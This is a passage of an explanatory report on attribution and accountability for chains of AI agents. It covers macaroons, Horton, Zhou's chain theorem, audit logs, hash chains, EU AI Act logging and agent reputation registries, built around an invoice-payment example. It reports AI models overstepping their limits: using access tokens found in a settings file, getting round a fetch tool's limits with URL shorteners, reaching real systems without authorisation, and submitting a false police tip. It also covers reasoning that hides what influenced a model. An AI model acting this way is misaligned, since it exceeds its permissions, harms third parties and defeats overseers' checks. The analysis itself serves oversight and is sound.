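*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) avoids this comparison by using a token whose authority any holder can narrow but not widen. A macaroon is a list of restrictions followed by a code that protects them. The code comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

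The payment service starts with a secret key, K, and a token number. It uses each code as the key for the next one:

```
c0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7301")
c1 = HMAC(c0, "payee on approved list")
c2 = HMAC(c1, "amount <= 5000")
```

The invoice agent receives the three messages and the last code, c2. When it hands over a bill of 1,940 euros from supplier 112, it adds three restrictions without contacting the payment service:

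```
c3 = HMAC(c2, "payee = supplier 112")
c4 = HMAC(c3, "amount <= 1940")
c5 = HMAC(c4, "time < 15:00")
```

The sub-agent receives all six messages but only one code, c5. When it requests a payment, the payment service starts from K, recomputes the codes and compares the last one with c5. It then checks every restriction against the request.

Suppose the sub-agent tries to get more authority. It can't remove the time limit, because it would need c4, which it can't work out from c5. If it changes 1940 to 4940, the final code the service computes won't match c5. It can add "amount <= 8000" and compute a valid new code, but the service applies all the restrictions, so the limit is still 1,940 euros.

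López-Alt (2013) formally studied the security of these constructions in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. According to Birgisson and colleagues, the work gives complete proofs for three of them and shows that some of the encryption must also protect messages from alteration.

The proofs don't cover everything that could go wrong with a payment. The invoice agent still has c2, so anyone who takes control of it can use the wider token. A macaroon is also a bearer token, and the sub-agent could pay the 1,940 euros twice before 15:00 unless the payment service counts how many times the token is used. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that would prevent the repeat payment by setting aside part of a total spending limit for each payment and then issuing a credential that works only once.

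Another drawback is that only the payment service can verify an HMAC-based macaroon. An auditor would need K to check it, and anyone with K can create new macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with public keys that avoids this.

### A restriction on the model

The company may want to allow payments only while the sub-agent uses model-A, the model the company tested it with. The invoice agent can add "model = model-A" to the macaroon, just as it added the amount. The sub-agent can't remove this restriction, but the payment service can't check which model the sub-agent is using.

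If the service cannot confirm the restriction, it has to refuse the payment. If it accepts a model name in the request as proof, the firm can send "model-A" no matter which model it uses.

Macaroons allow a stronger check by an outside party. Birgisson and colleagues suggest such checks for logins, virus scans and risk analysis, and the company could set one up for the model:

1. The invoice agent creates a new key and encrypts it, together with the condition "model = model-A", for a checking service. It also encrypts the key in a form that the payment service can open, and adds both to the macaroon as a restriction.
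2. The sub-agent sends the first encrypted message to the checker, with evidence of its model.
3. If the evidence is good enough, the checker uses the new key to make a second macaroon, which might be valid for one minute.
4. The sub-agent ties the second macaroon to the first, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere, and sends both with the payment request.
5. The payment service recovers the key and verifies both macaroons.

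The payment service doesn't need any direct relationship with the checker, but the invoice agent has to know the checker and trust it.

| Restriction | What the payment service compares it with | How the firm could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount up to 1,940 euros | The amount it is about to send | By repeating the payment, if the service sets no total limit |
| Payee is supplier 112 | The account it is about to pay | It couldn't, if the service's supplier records are correct |
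| Model is model-A, according to the sub-agent | A name in the request | By sending the approved name |
| Model is model-A, according to a checker | The checker's macaroon | By giving the checker false evidence, or changing the model after the check |

The cryptography is equally strong in all four rows. A hardware attestation that covers the model's weights would give the checker good evidence, but a copy of the provider's reply would be weak evidence because the firm could edit the model name. With Zhou's certificates, a sub-agent's certificate can allow only models that the certificate above it allows, but there too the model is only declared.

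### Horton and responsibility

A macaroon also doesn't show who used it or who added each restriction. Critics made a similar complaint about capability systems in general, because a capability works for whoever holds it, while an access list shows an administrator whom to blame and whose access to cut off. Miller, Donnelley and Karp answered this criticism in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007) with Horton, a protocol that adds attribution without changing the programs or the capability system beneath them.

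Horton places an intermediary program at each end of a connection. When the invoice agent sends a request to the sub-agent, the company's intermediary logs that the firm is responsible for carrying it out, and the firm's intermediary logs that the company is responsible for making it. Either side can end the relationship by shutting off its own intermediary.

The difficult case is an introduction, in which the invoice agent shares its access to the payment service with the sub-agent. If it passed on its own connection, the payment service would attribute the sub-agent's actions to the company. With Horton, the invoice agent asks the payment service to create a separate connection for the sub-agent. The payment service labels this connection with the firm's identity and seals it so that only the firm can open it. The invoice agent then passes the sealed connection to the sub-agent.

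The seal stops the invoice agent from using the new connection itself and getting the firm blamed for it. But the invoice agent could still give the firm a fake connection and make the payment service look responsible for bad results. Horton therefore adds an exchange of sealed messages, which the firm can complete only if the connection came from the payment service.

If the company replaced the firm with a competitor, the payment service would create a new connection with a new label. Its log would list the two firms' payments separately, and it could shut off the first firm without interrupting the invoice agent. But if the firm replaced only the sub-agent's model, the log would show no change. In Horton, an identity belongs to whoever holds a particular secret, much like a private key, and the firm's software would keep the same secret when the model changed. The log would correctly identify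 the firm as responsible but wouldn't help an investigator find out why the sub-agent had started to behave differently.

The firm could create a new identity for each configuration, but this would depend on its honesty. Horton also can't prove that two identities belong to separate parties. A dishonest company could invent a "firm", introduce it to the payment service and blame it for payments the company made itself. Miller and colleagues would have the payment service shift blame from the company to the firm only once it knew the two were independent. It would have to learn this by some means other than Horton, such as a contract.

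### Zhou's chain theorem

Knowing who is responsible for each agent doesn't show whether the agents used the models they declared. For a single agent, an auditor may be able to check this by replaying recorded requests. Zhou's chain theorem covers chains in which some agents allow such replay and others don't.

Suppose the company divides the invoice work among three agents. A reader extracts the amount from each invoice, a matcher compares it with the purchase order and writes a payment instruction, and the payment sub-agent sends the money. An auditor can check the reader and the payment sub-agent, but can't replay the matcher's work because its model's answers vary too much.

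An invoice for 1,940 euros arrives. The matcher, which is secretly running a different model, writes an instruction to pay 4,940 euros, and the payment sub-agent pays it. The auditor later runs the payment sub-agent's declared model on the recorded instruction and gets the same payment. The check passes because the sub-agent did what its declared model would have done with that instruction, but the check can't show that the matcher's declared model would have written the instruction.

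In general, the chain starts with a person and continues through agents numbered from 1 to n. Zhou defines the chain's "verifiability depth", k, as the position of the first agent that nobody can check:

```
If k < n, then for every agent i after k,
nobody can verify that i's output came from
a legitimate computation starting with the person.
```

The proof repeats the argument about the matcher at each step. Agent k's output may be wrong, so agent k + 1 may correctly process a wrong input and pass the result to agent k + 2, and so on to the end of the chain.

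The depth doesn't show whether an auditor can check the last agent. Zhou sets it to n if every agent can be checked, but it is also n if only the last one can't be. Zhou also advises putting the most reproducible models in the middle of a chain, where one uncheckable agent affects all the later ones, and leaving the least reproducible for the end. In the invoice example, this would give the job of sending money to the model that is hardest to check.

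The theorem concerns where an output came from, not whether it is correct. An uncheckable matcher may write perfect instructions, and three fully checkable agents could faithfully process a fraudster's invoice. A clerk can compare a payment with the invoice and purchase order without knowing which model was involved. Zhou allows for such checkpoints, after which later outputs count as verifiable again. A person can review the work, the uncheckable agent can run on hardware that proves which model it used, or the company can run the step twice and compare the results.

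The theorem also treats each agent as either checkable or not, but replay leaves some doubt about each agent, and that doubt adds up along a chain. If the three agents had each passed 50 checks, the earlier limit of 8.8% would apply to each one. In the worst case, they would fail on different invoices, and about 26% of invoices would be affected. Confidence could also drop from 99% for each limit alone to 97% for all three together.

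### When a delegate changes

Recent research on delegation focuses more on replacing an agent than on changes inside one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which states what the agent may do and refers to the other two, for example by their hashes.

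If the agent's token names the model and someone reissues the token after a swap, its hash changes and the user has to sign a new delegation. If the token contains only a permanent identifier, the old delegation remains valid. South and colleagues allow either kind of token. They also recommend an expiry date or a way to revoke the delegation, which would help if the user found out about the swap.

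One proposal is for the receiving agent to turn its instructions into exact permissions. The invoice agent might write to a sub-agent, "Pay what we owe supplier 112 for March." The sub-agent would reply with its interpretation, such as one payment to supplier 112 of up to 1,940 euros, for the invoice agent or a person to approve. A new model might interpret the next instruction differently, but ordinary software could still enforce the permissions already approved. But when the receiving agent belongs to another organisation, the company may have to rely on that organisation to enforce them.

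*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a framework in which replacing a delegate is normal. An agent that hands out work should be able to switch delegates partway through if the first one slows down, overspends, fails a check or stops responding. A contract can name a backup. If the failed step is critical and can't be undone, the work should stop or go to a person. Sending money would often meet both conditions.

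A replacement agent has to show that it has the right skills and agree to monitoring, and it must receive only the permissions its part of the task needs. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent may be good at its own job but poor at judging other agents. Such an agent may need an outside verifier to approve the transfer of permissions.

Tomašev and colleagues' list of reasons to switch delegates doesn't include a change of model within the same delegate. The company might notice such a change only if the results got worse, and it may not be able to observe agents further down the chain directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one it hired and send a signed report up the chain. Their sample report gives the task completed, a quality score and the computing time used, but not the model used. The company could require the firm to add the model's name, but would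 still have to trust the firm to report it accurately.

They also call for cancelling tokens along the whole chain as soon as an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. OAuth token exchange doesn't guarantee this. Cancelling everything could also interrupt other work, because agents don't always form a single chain. For example, the payment sub-agent might also reimburse employees on behalf of the company's expenses agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that can revoke one link between agents and keep a shared agent available as long as another independent authorisation remains valid. This works well if the invoice agent is the problem. But if the firm has given the sub-agent an untested model, cutting its link to the invoice agent would leave the same model paying expenses, so the company would have to revoke both links.

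## What an audit log must record to show which agent acted

Before the company cuts a link in a chain of agents, it has to find out which agent made the payment it is worried about. For the 4,800 euros that the invoice agent paid twice, the payment service's ordinary log might contain this line:

```
Tue 10:42:07   accounts-payable   send payment   4,800.00   accepted
```

The log line is accurate, but several programs may use that account. Otsuka and colleagues report that some organisations let agents inherit human credentials, so the account sometimes belongs to a person. The log would then contain a clerk's name, and the clerk might have to prove that someone else made the payment.

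An agent can also use a credential that nobody gave it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 came across valid access tokens in a settings file for a local government's online property map, then used them to query the map's server. If the server identified callers only by token, it would have logged those queries as coming from the map.

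The company's own log may contain a model name, but this is often copied from the agent's settings, which specify the model the agent requested. If a fallback model answered instead, the log would name the wrong model.

### One payment, field by field

A more useful entry for the same payment might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```
time:             Tuesday, 10:42:07
agent:            invoice-agent, process 4
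grant:            G-17, version 2, from the finance director
responsible:      head of accounts
model requested:  model-b
model reported:   model-b-0911
prompt hash:      e41c
tool manifest:    90ab
inputs:           email 5561, hash 3d7f
                  supplier notes, hash a802
call:             send payment; supplier 207; 4,800 euros
result:           accepted, payment number 66120
approval:         not required below 5,000 euros
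```

The log must record the grant's version number because the finance director may later replace the grant, and an investigator has to know which limits applied when the agent acted. The log also needs a separate field for the person responsible for the agent, since whoever approved it may not supervise it.

A difference between the model requested and the model reported would suggest an alias or a fallback. The company should also save the provider's reference number for the request so that the provider can look up the request in its records.

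A prompt hash is useful only if the company also keeps the text that produced it. If the software inserts the current date into the prompt, the hash will change every day, so the company should hash the fixed instructions separately from the inserted details.

The model may also have received different instructions from the ones the company hashed. The developer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic announcement about safeguards to limit Fable 5's effectiveness when someone uses it to develop competing models. The safeguards would change the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply a small trained add-on. Users wouldn't see them, and requests wouldn't be switched to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it reportedly reversed the policy later. While such a safeguard was active, a customer's log could contain the correct model name and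 prompt hash and still miss the change.

The logged inputs should include any notes from the agent's memory, because a tool or prompt hash doesn't cover them. For the duplicate payment, the inputs might be the most helpful field, because they could show that the agent had received an invoice the first time and a reminder letter the second.

The log should record the final values the software sent in each call and where each request ended up. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A log of only the requested addresses would show the shortened links but not the pages they led to.

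The approval field should never be empty, because an empty field could mean that the payment needed no approval, that the approval step failed, or that somebody forgot to record the approval.

Most of this information comes from the operator, which may be the party under investigation. The table shows who supplies each field and what could confirm it.

| Field | Who supplies it | Independent evidence |
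|---|---|---|
| Grant, person responsible, approval | The operator | A signature from the person who approved |
| Model requested | The operator's software | The provider's record of the request |
| Model reported | The model provider | Hardware attestation that covers the weights, where the provider offers it |
| Prompt hash | The operator's software | A dated copy of the prompt that the operator can't edit |
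| Tool manifest hash | The operator's software, using suppliers' descriptions | The record of a separate proxy that handles every tool call |
| Inputs | The operator's mail system and memory store | The sender's copy of an email; often nothing for memory |
| Call | The operator's software | The payment service's record |
| Result | The payment service | The bank statement |

If the company had an entry like this for both payments, an investigator could compare them. Suppose the prompt and tool hashes matched, but the model was different and the second input was a reminder letter. The investigator could then rule out an edited prompt, which would leave the different model and the letter as possible causes. Running the old model on the letter would help to separate them.

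### What OpenTelemetry records

Many companies would build such a log on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives programs a common format for recording what they do. The versions of its generative AI conventions released by early 2026 had separate fields for the requested model (`gen_ai.request.model`) and the model that responded (`gen_ai.response.model`). They also had fields for the agent's name and identifier, the conversation, and the name of each tool the agent called.

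The conventions also had fields for system instructions, messages, tool definitions, and the inputs and outputs of each tool call. Developers had to turn these fields on because their contents may be sensitive or very large. A company that kept the default settings could therefore learn that the invoice agent had called the payment tool, but not whom it had paid.

The format had no standard field for the grant, the person responsible, an approval or a prompt hash. Developers can add their own fields, so the company could record the whole entry above in this format, but other organisations' software might not be able to interpret the additions.

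A common format doesn't stop anyone from editing the records. Zhou argues that OpenTelemetry records alone are not a reliable way to trace an attack that spreads through several agents, and proposes a ledger that combines a hash chain with signatures.

### Linking entries with a hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. If r is an entry's contents, H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two pieces of text, the hash of entry i is:

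```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) ∥ r_i)
```

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. A chain of three payments might look like this, again with invented hashes:

```
r1 = Monday   09:05  model-a  1,940 euros  supplier 112
h1 = H(0000 ∥ r1) = 5c1e

r2 = Tuesday  10:42  model-b  4,800 euros  supplier 207
h2 = H(5c1e ∥ r2) = b937

r3 = Tuesday  11:15  model-b    620 euros  supplier 31
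h3 = H(b937 ∥ r3) = 20da
```

Suppose a manager who chose the cheaper model changes "model-b" to "model-a" in the second entry to hide that model's part in the duplicate payment. An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash gets 7f40, which doesn't match the recorded b937. If the manager also replaces b937 with 7f40, the third hash no longer matches. Deleting the second entry also causes a mismatch in the third hash, which depends on it.

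But a manager who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, and the altered chain would then be consistent. So the company has to put a recent hash somewhere the manager can't reach. For example, it could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. If the auditor received 20da on Tuesday, any chain that ends Tuesday with a different hash must be false. The auditor doesn't need to see the payments to check this. The manager could still alter newer entries undetected until the company sends the next hash.

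### Signatures from both sides

A hash chain protects one party's log, but it doesn't settle a dispute between two parties. Suppose the company says it requested a payment of 480 euros and the payment service says the request was for 4,800. Each could show an intact chain that supports its version.

Both parties can avoid this by signing each exchange. The invoice agent's software signs the request, and the payment service signs a receipt that covers the request and the result. Each keeps a copy. The company can no longer deny asking for 4,800 euros, and the service can't change the amount without invalidating the company's signature.

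Each record in Zhou's ledger contains the agents' identifiers, hashes of their certificates, hashes of the input and output, and the details needed to rerun the model. The signature on the input also helps with a later rerun, because an agent can't claim it received a different instruction unless the sender is dishonest too. In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents making real model calls, Zhou's certificates, ledger and other checks added less than 0.02% to the running time.

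Zhou also used the ledger to trace attacks from Nemotron-AIQ, a dataset of attacks on agents. In one type, text planted in a search result passes from agent to agent and corrupts the final answer. The ledger stores hashes of the text at every step, so an investigator can find where the planted text entered. Tracing happens after the attack, so it helps with attribution but does not prevent the harm.

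| Problem | Hash chain, with a recent hash held elsewhere | Signatures from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| The company edits an old payment in its log | Detects it | Detects it, if the payment service kept its copy |
| The company deletes an old payment from its log | Detects it | Detects it, if someone compares the two logs |
| The company denies making a request | Doesn't settle it | Settles it |
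| The provider reports the wrong model | Misses it | Misses it |
| Neither party records an action | Misses it | Misses it |

The fourth row matters most after a swap. The company's software copies the reported name into the log as given, so the hash and both signatures will be valid even if the name is false. Zhou writes that signing "proves attribution, not computational fidelity".

A record can also contain false information without anyone being dishonest. In four cybersecurity tests described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. An exact copy of the instructions would have included the false statement, so investigators needed separate evidence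 of where the traffic went.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

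Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its own test logs. Police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The police and Anthropic each had only part of the evidence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records. Those records confirmed that the tip existed, that it had gone to spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police couldn't have identified the model from them, because it had left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic's records showed which model it was, its task, its instructions and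 the text it wrote. Together, the two sets of records established what happened in unusual detail, but only because Anthropic looked for the incident and chose to report it.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for credible outside verification. The police could check the tip against their own website, but the claim that Haiku 4.5 wrote it still depends on Anthropic's account.

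The amount of data partly explains why such incidents take so long to find. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts, which are full records of a model's work on a task. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August, while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

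Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it found the police tip. The findings don't conflict, since Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe, but a search for break-ins can easily miss a form that a model should not have submitted.

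Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably. Bot Mutiny reports that a new tool blocked all the described cases when the company tested it on them, but this is weak evidence about cases nobody has found yet. For the invoice agent, a daily search for repeated invoice numbers would have found the duplicate payment within a day, without anyone reading a transcript.

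### What a complete log may not explain

Anthropic had the full transcript but was still cautious about why Haiku 4.5 sent the tip. It wrote that the model "appears to have only been producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. A log can show what a model received and did without showing why it acted.

A model may act differently when it gets the same input again. Suppose the company reruns the invoice agent 20 times on the reminder letter, and the agent pays in 14 of those runs. When the company removes a note about supplier 207 from the agent's memory, the agent pays in only 1 of 20 runs. The note probably makes duplicate payments more likely. But the agent sometimes pays without it, so the company can't be certain that the note caused Tuesday's payment.

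These experiments also require the original model, which the provider may have retired even if the company saved its name. A company with high-risk agents could run them soon after an incident, or use a model whose weights it can keep.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is useful evidence of why an agent acted, but it can omit what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the operator has even less to examine.

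The invoice agent's stored reasoning might read "this invoice is due today". An investigator should treat that as a lead and check it against the email, the due date and the payment history. The reasoning was wrong if the invoice wasn't due, but even if it was, the memory note could still have caused the agent's action.

### Privacy, retention and EU law

The records that help an investigator most are often the most sensitive. The invoice agent's inputs include names, bank details and whatever else people put in their emails. Transcripts may also contain credentials. A full record of the property map case would probably include the working tokens that Claude Mythos 5 found.

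Zhou's ledger protects privacy by storing hashes instead of the contents, but this works poorly for short or predictable values. There are only about 500,000 possible payments between 0 and 5,000 euros, counting every cent, and a computer could hash them all in about a second to find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the contents before hashing them, and keeping that value with the contents.

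This arrangement also lets the company delete an email and its random value while keeping the chain for years. The chain still passes every check because it contains only the email's hash, but nobody can then read the email that led to the payment. The company could reasonably keep model names, prompt versions and approvals for as long as its payment records, and the full inputs for a shorter period that is still long enough to cover problems discovered late.

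The EU's AI Act sets minimum periods for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include systems for screening job applicants. An agent that only pays company invoices probably falls outside this class. Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works.
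- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 places the same six-month minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system, for logs under their control.

The Act defines a system's provider as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that built a recruitment agent on a rented model could therefore be both the agent's provider and its deployer. The words "under their control" would limit the company's duty to its own logs, so that duty might not cover records on the model provider's servers.

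Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and those contents don't include the model version, prompt hash or tool manifest. But since the logs must help to identify substantial modifications, an operator still has good reason to record changes of model.

In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

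Six months would have been long enough for Anthropic to find the Philadelphia tip but not the January break-in, which it found only after going back through its transcripts in August.

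## Whether a track record can follow an agent whose model changes

Logs help an investigator after something has gone wrong. A business deciding whether to hire an unfamiliar agent usually can't see the agent's logs, so it may rely on its track record instead. Suppose the company starts offering its invoice agent to other firms, and 400 customers rate its work at an average of 96 out of 100. The company then moves the agent to a cheaper model under the same name. New customers still see 96, although all of those ratings are for the old model's work.

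If the new model's work deserves a score of only 60, a plain average reflects the drop slowly, taking another 80 ratings to fall to 90.

### Reputation as a loop

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes reputation as a loop. Customers judge someone's work, rewarding good work with more business and punishing bad work by staying away. Their judgements add up to a reputation, which helps other people decide whom to trust with the next job, and they judge that job in turn. For example, eBay sellers with strong histories can charge more, and Uber can remove drivers whose ratings fall too low.

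The loop helps customers predict how someone will behave, and it also gives that person a reason to behave well. Hu and colleagues argue that it fails on both counts for language-model agents, because of four features:

- **Replaceable parts:** the agent's name stays the same after a swap or a change to its memory.
- **Switchable persona:** a model plays whatever character its instructions describe. In one study they cite, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic.
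- **Detachable memory:** using a model doesn't change its weights, and the operator can wipe its notes. An agent told that it has been punished may write an apology, but the lesson disappears with the text.
- **Cheap copying:** an operator can discard an agent with bad ratings and start an identical one within seconds.

The table lists the eight conditions that Hu and colleagues say reputation needs, and the features that undermine each one. They trace all eight to having a body that lasts, suffers and is hard to copy. The last column lists what might meet each condition without such a body.

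| Condition | What it requires | What undermines it | A possible substitute for a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party still exists | Replaceable parts, cheap copying | A name tied to one configuration or operator |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Replaceable parts, switchable persona | An unchanged configuration, or new tests after a change |
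| Iteration | The same parties deal with each other repeatedly | Replaceable parts, switchable persona | An operator that wants repeat customers |
| Memory | Both sides keep a record | Detachable memory, cheap copying | Records that the operator and customers keep |
| Observability | Other people can learn what happened | Replaceable parts, switchable persona | Logs, and ratings from verified customers |
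| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts | Detachable memory, cheap copying | An owner who loses money |
| Costly identity | Starting again is expensive | Replaceable parts, cheap copying | A deposit |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust | Detachable memory, cheap copying | Competing operators who watch the market |

Hu and colleagues call the invoice agent's case "config-swap laundering", because a good record built up under one model passes to its replacement. They also describe operators who escape a bad record by starting a new agent, and fraudsters who copy a trusted agent's behaviour and alter the copy.

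### What a sanction has to reach

Reviews can help someone choose a kettle, even though a kettle feels nothing, as long as the manufacturer keeps selling the same kettle. Hu and colleagues reply to a similar objection that manufactured goods are physically stable and their makers are liable for defects, whereas an agent's configuration can change without notice. This is a good reply, but it implies that the problem is the changing configuration rather than the agent's lack of feeling.

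There is some evidence that trustworthiness doesn't carry over between models. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined successive versions of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). In an exploratory analysis, 47.5% of the changes from one generation to the next worsened a trust-benchmark score. Customers therefore have little reason to assume a successor deserves its predecessor's rating.

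A sanction can improve behaviour only if it reaches someone who can change the agent. If the invoice agent loses customers, the company loses income and can restore the old model. The model doesn't need to remember or regret anything. Firms keep their reputations through staff changes in the same way. When a good chef leaves, a restaurant's owner has a reason to hire another good one, because the owner bears the loss if customers stop coming.

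Hu and colleagues accept that corporate reputation works, but say it depends on people, such as shareholders who lose wealth, executives who face prosecution and employees who lose jobs. The same is true of a company that operates an agent. They also accept that today's agents on rented models have identifiable operators who can bear consequences, but they worry that such operators will become less common. In long chains of agents, the person who takes the blame may have had little control, and some agents may have no owner.

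This argument is therefore strongest for agents without an accountable owner. It shows that customers shouldn't trust the invoice agent's old score after its model changes, but reputation may still affect the company.

Better-trained models wouldn't fully answer the argument. Hu and colleagues point out that good behaviour belongs to a particular configuration, so it can be lost if an operator replaces a safe model with a worse one. An agent that kept learning might remember a sanction, but its behaviour would also keep changing, making old ratings less useful.

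### Rating the configuration or the operator

One solution is to attach ratings to an agent's configuration. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that when a provider changes the system behind an unchanged advertisement, earlier evidence should expire and the agent should go through new checks. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend cryptographically linking an agent's identity to its configuration and resetting its reputation after any change. This suggests that reputation could still be useful while a configuration stays the same.

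As with permissions, someone would have to decide how large a change must be to affect an agent's ratings. The registry could keep ratings from before a change and display them separately instead of erasing them, for example "96 from 400 customers on model-a; no ratings yet on model-b". It would still miss changes that the model provider makes without announcing them.

Making an agent start over without a track record may also be a mild penalty. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) tested a system that let good results on one skill raise trust in an agent's other skills. An agent with a new identity and no competence at the target task could win that task after eight episodes on an easier skill.

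Ratings could also follow the operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes arrangements in which new agents inherit their creators' reputation, which makes it harder to escape a bad record by creating more agents. For the invoice agent, an operator rating would still be relevant after the swap because the same company chose both models. It would be less useful for predicting the new model's mistakes, so customers would benefit from seeing both ratings. An operator rating also needs a reliable link to a real person or company, or the operator could escape a bad rating by registering again.

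### What ERC-8004 records

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a public system for finding and rating agents on the Ethereum blockchain, where it went live in January 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a number and links that number to a file describing the agent. A reputation registry attaches customers' feedback to the same number. A third registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as rerunning a job.

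When an agent's model changes, its record carries over with no note of the change. In the version before the January revision, Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification required the agent's file to include a name, a description and an image, but not the model or system prompt. The owner could choose to add the model's name. If the owner updated the file or transferred the agent, the feedback stayed with the agent's number.

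The revision didn't fix this. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, which follows the revised specification, clears an agent's payment address when the agent gets a new owner. It has no function for clearing the agent's ratings, although customers can revoke ratings they gave. A buyer of the invoice agent would therefore have to set a new payment address but would keep the score of 96.

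Someone who checks only an agent's ERC-8004 ownership record can also miss a change of owner. Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, a companion proposal, lets control of the agent pass with the sale of another digital token while that record stays the same.

In the *ERC-8004* thread on Ethereum's discussion forum, a developer pointed out that the language model wasn't part of the agent's signature, even though different models can behave very differently. The reply was that services which depend on a particular model should use re-execution or attestation, and that otherwise "it is fine to simply rely on reputation". But a record earned by the old model is weak evidence about the new one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied the system until 13 May, reports that the registry for independent checks wasn't available on the main networks either.

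### Fake ratings

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Only 3% to 15% of the agents on each blockchain had both a valid file and a declared service. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or completed task.

The registry's own summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. Suppose *n* ratings average *m*, and an attacker wants to move the average to *t*. The attacker needs one rating, *v*:

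```
v = (n + 1)t - nm
```

The invoice agent has 400 ratings with an average of 96, so a single rating of −38,400 would reduce its average to zero. Even if ratings were limited to between 0 and 100, one rating of 100 would lift the median agent on each blockchain to a score of 90. The median cost of submitting a rating ranged from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum.

ERC-8004 prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a new account. Xiong and colleagues looked for such ratings by tracing which accounts had first received money from a common source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A legitimate platform might pay to set up its users' accounts, so shared funding doesn't prove fraud, but many of the flagged groups also reused the same scores and labels. Without the flagged ratings, 15.8% of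 rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no ratings.

The sums involved were small. On Base, the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70. The study didn't establish whether fake ratings had caused any losses, and it didn't measure model changes.

Some protections against fake ratings would make a model swap harder to notice. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or a trimmed average, so that one extreme rating has little effect. If the invoice agent's 400 old ratings were all above 90, its median would stay above 90 until the new model had received at least 400 poor ones.

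Giving recent ratings more weight has the opposite effect. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a score that moves part of the way towards each new result. If it moved 5% of the way each time, four ratings of 60 would bring the invoice agent from 96 to below 90. But two malicious ratings of zero would do the same. Requiring proof of payment with each rating would make such attacks more expensive without hiding the effect of a new model.

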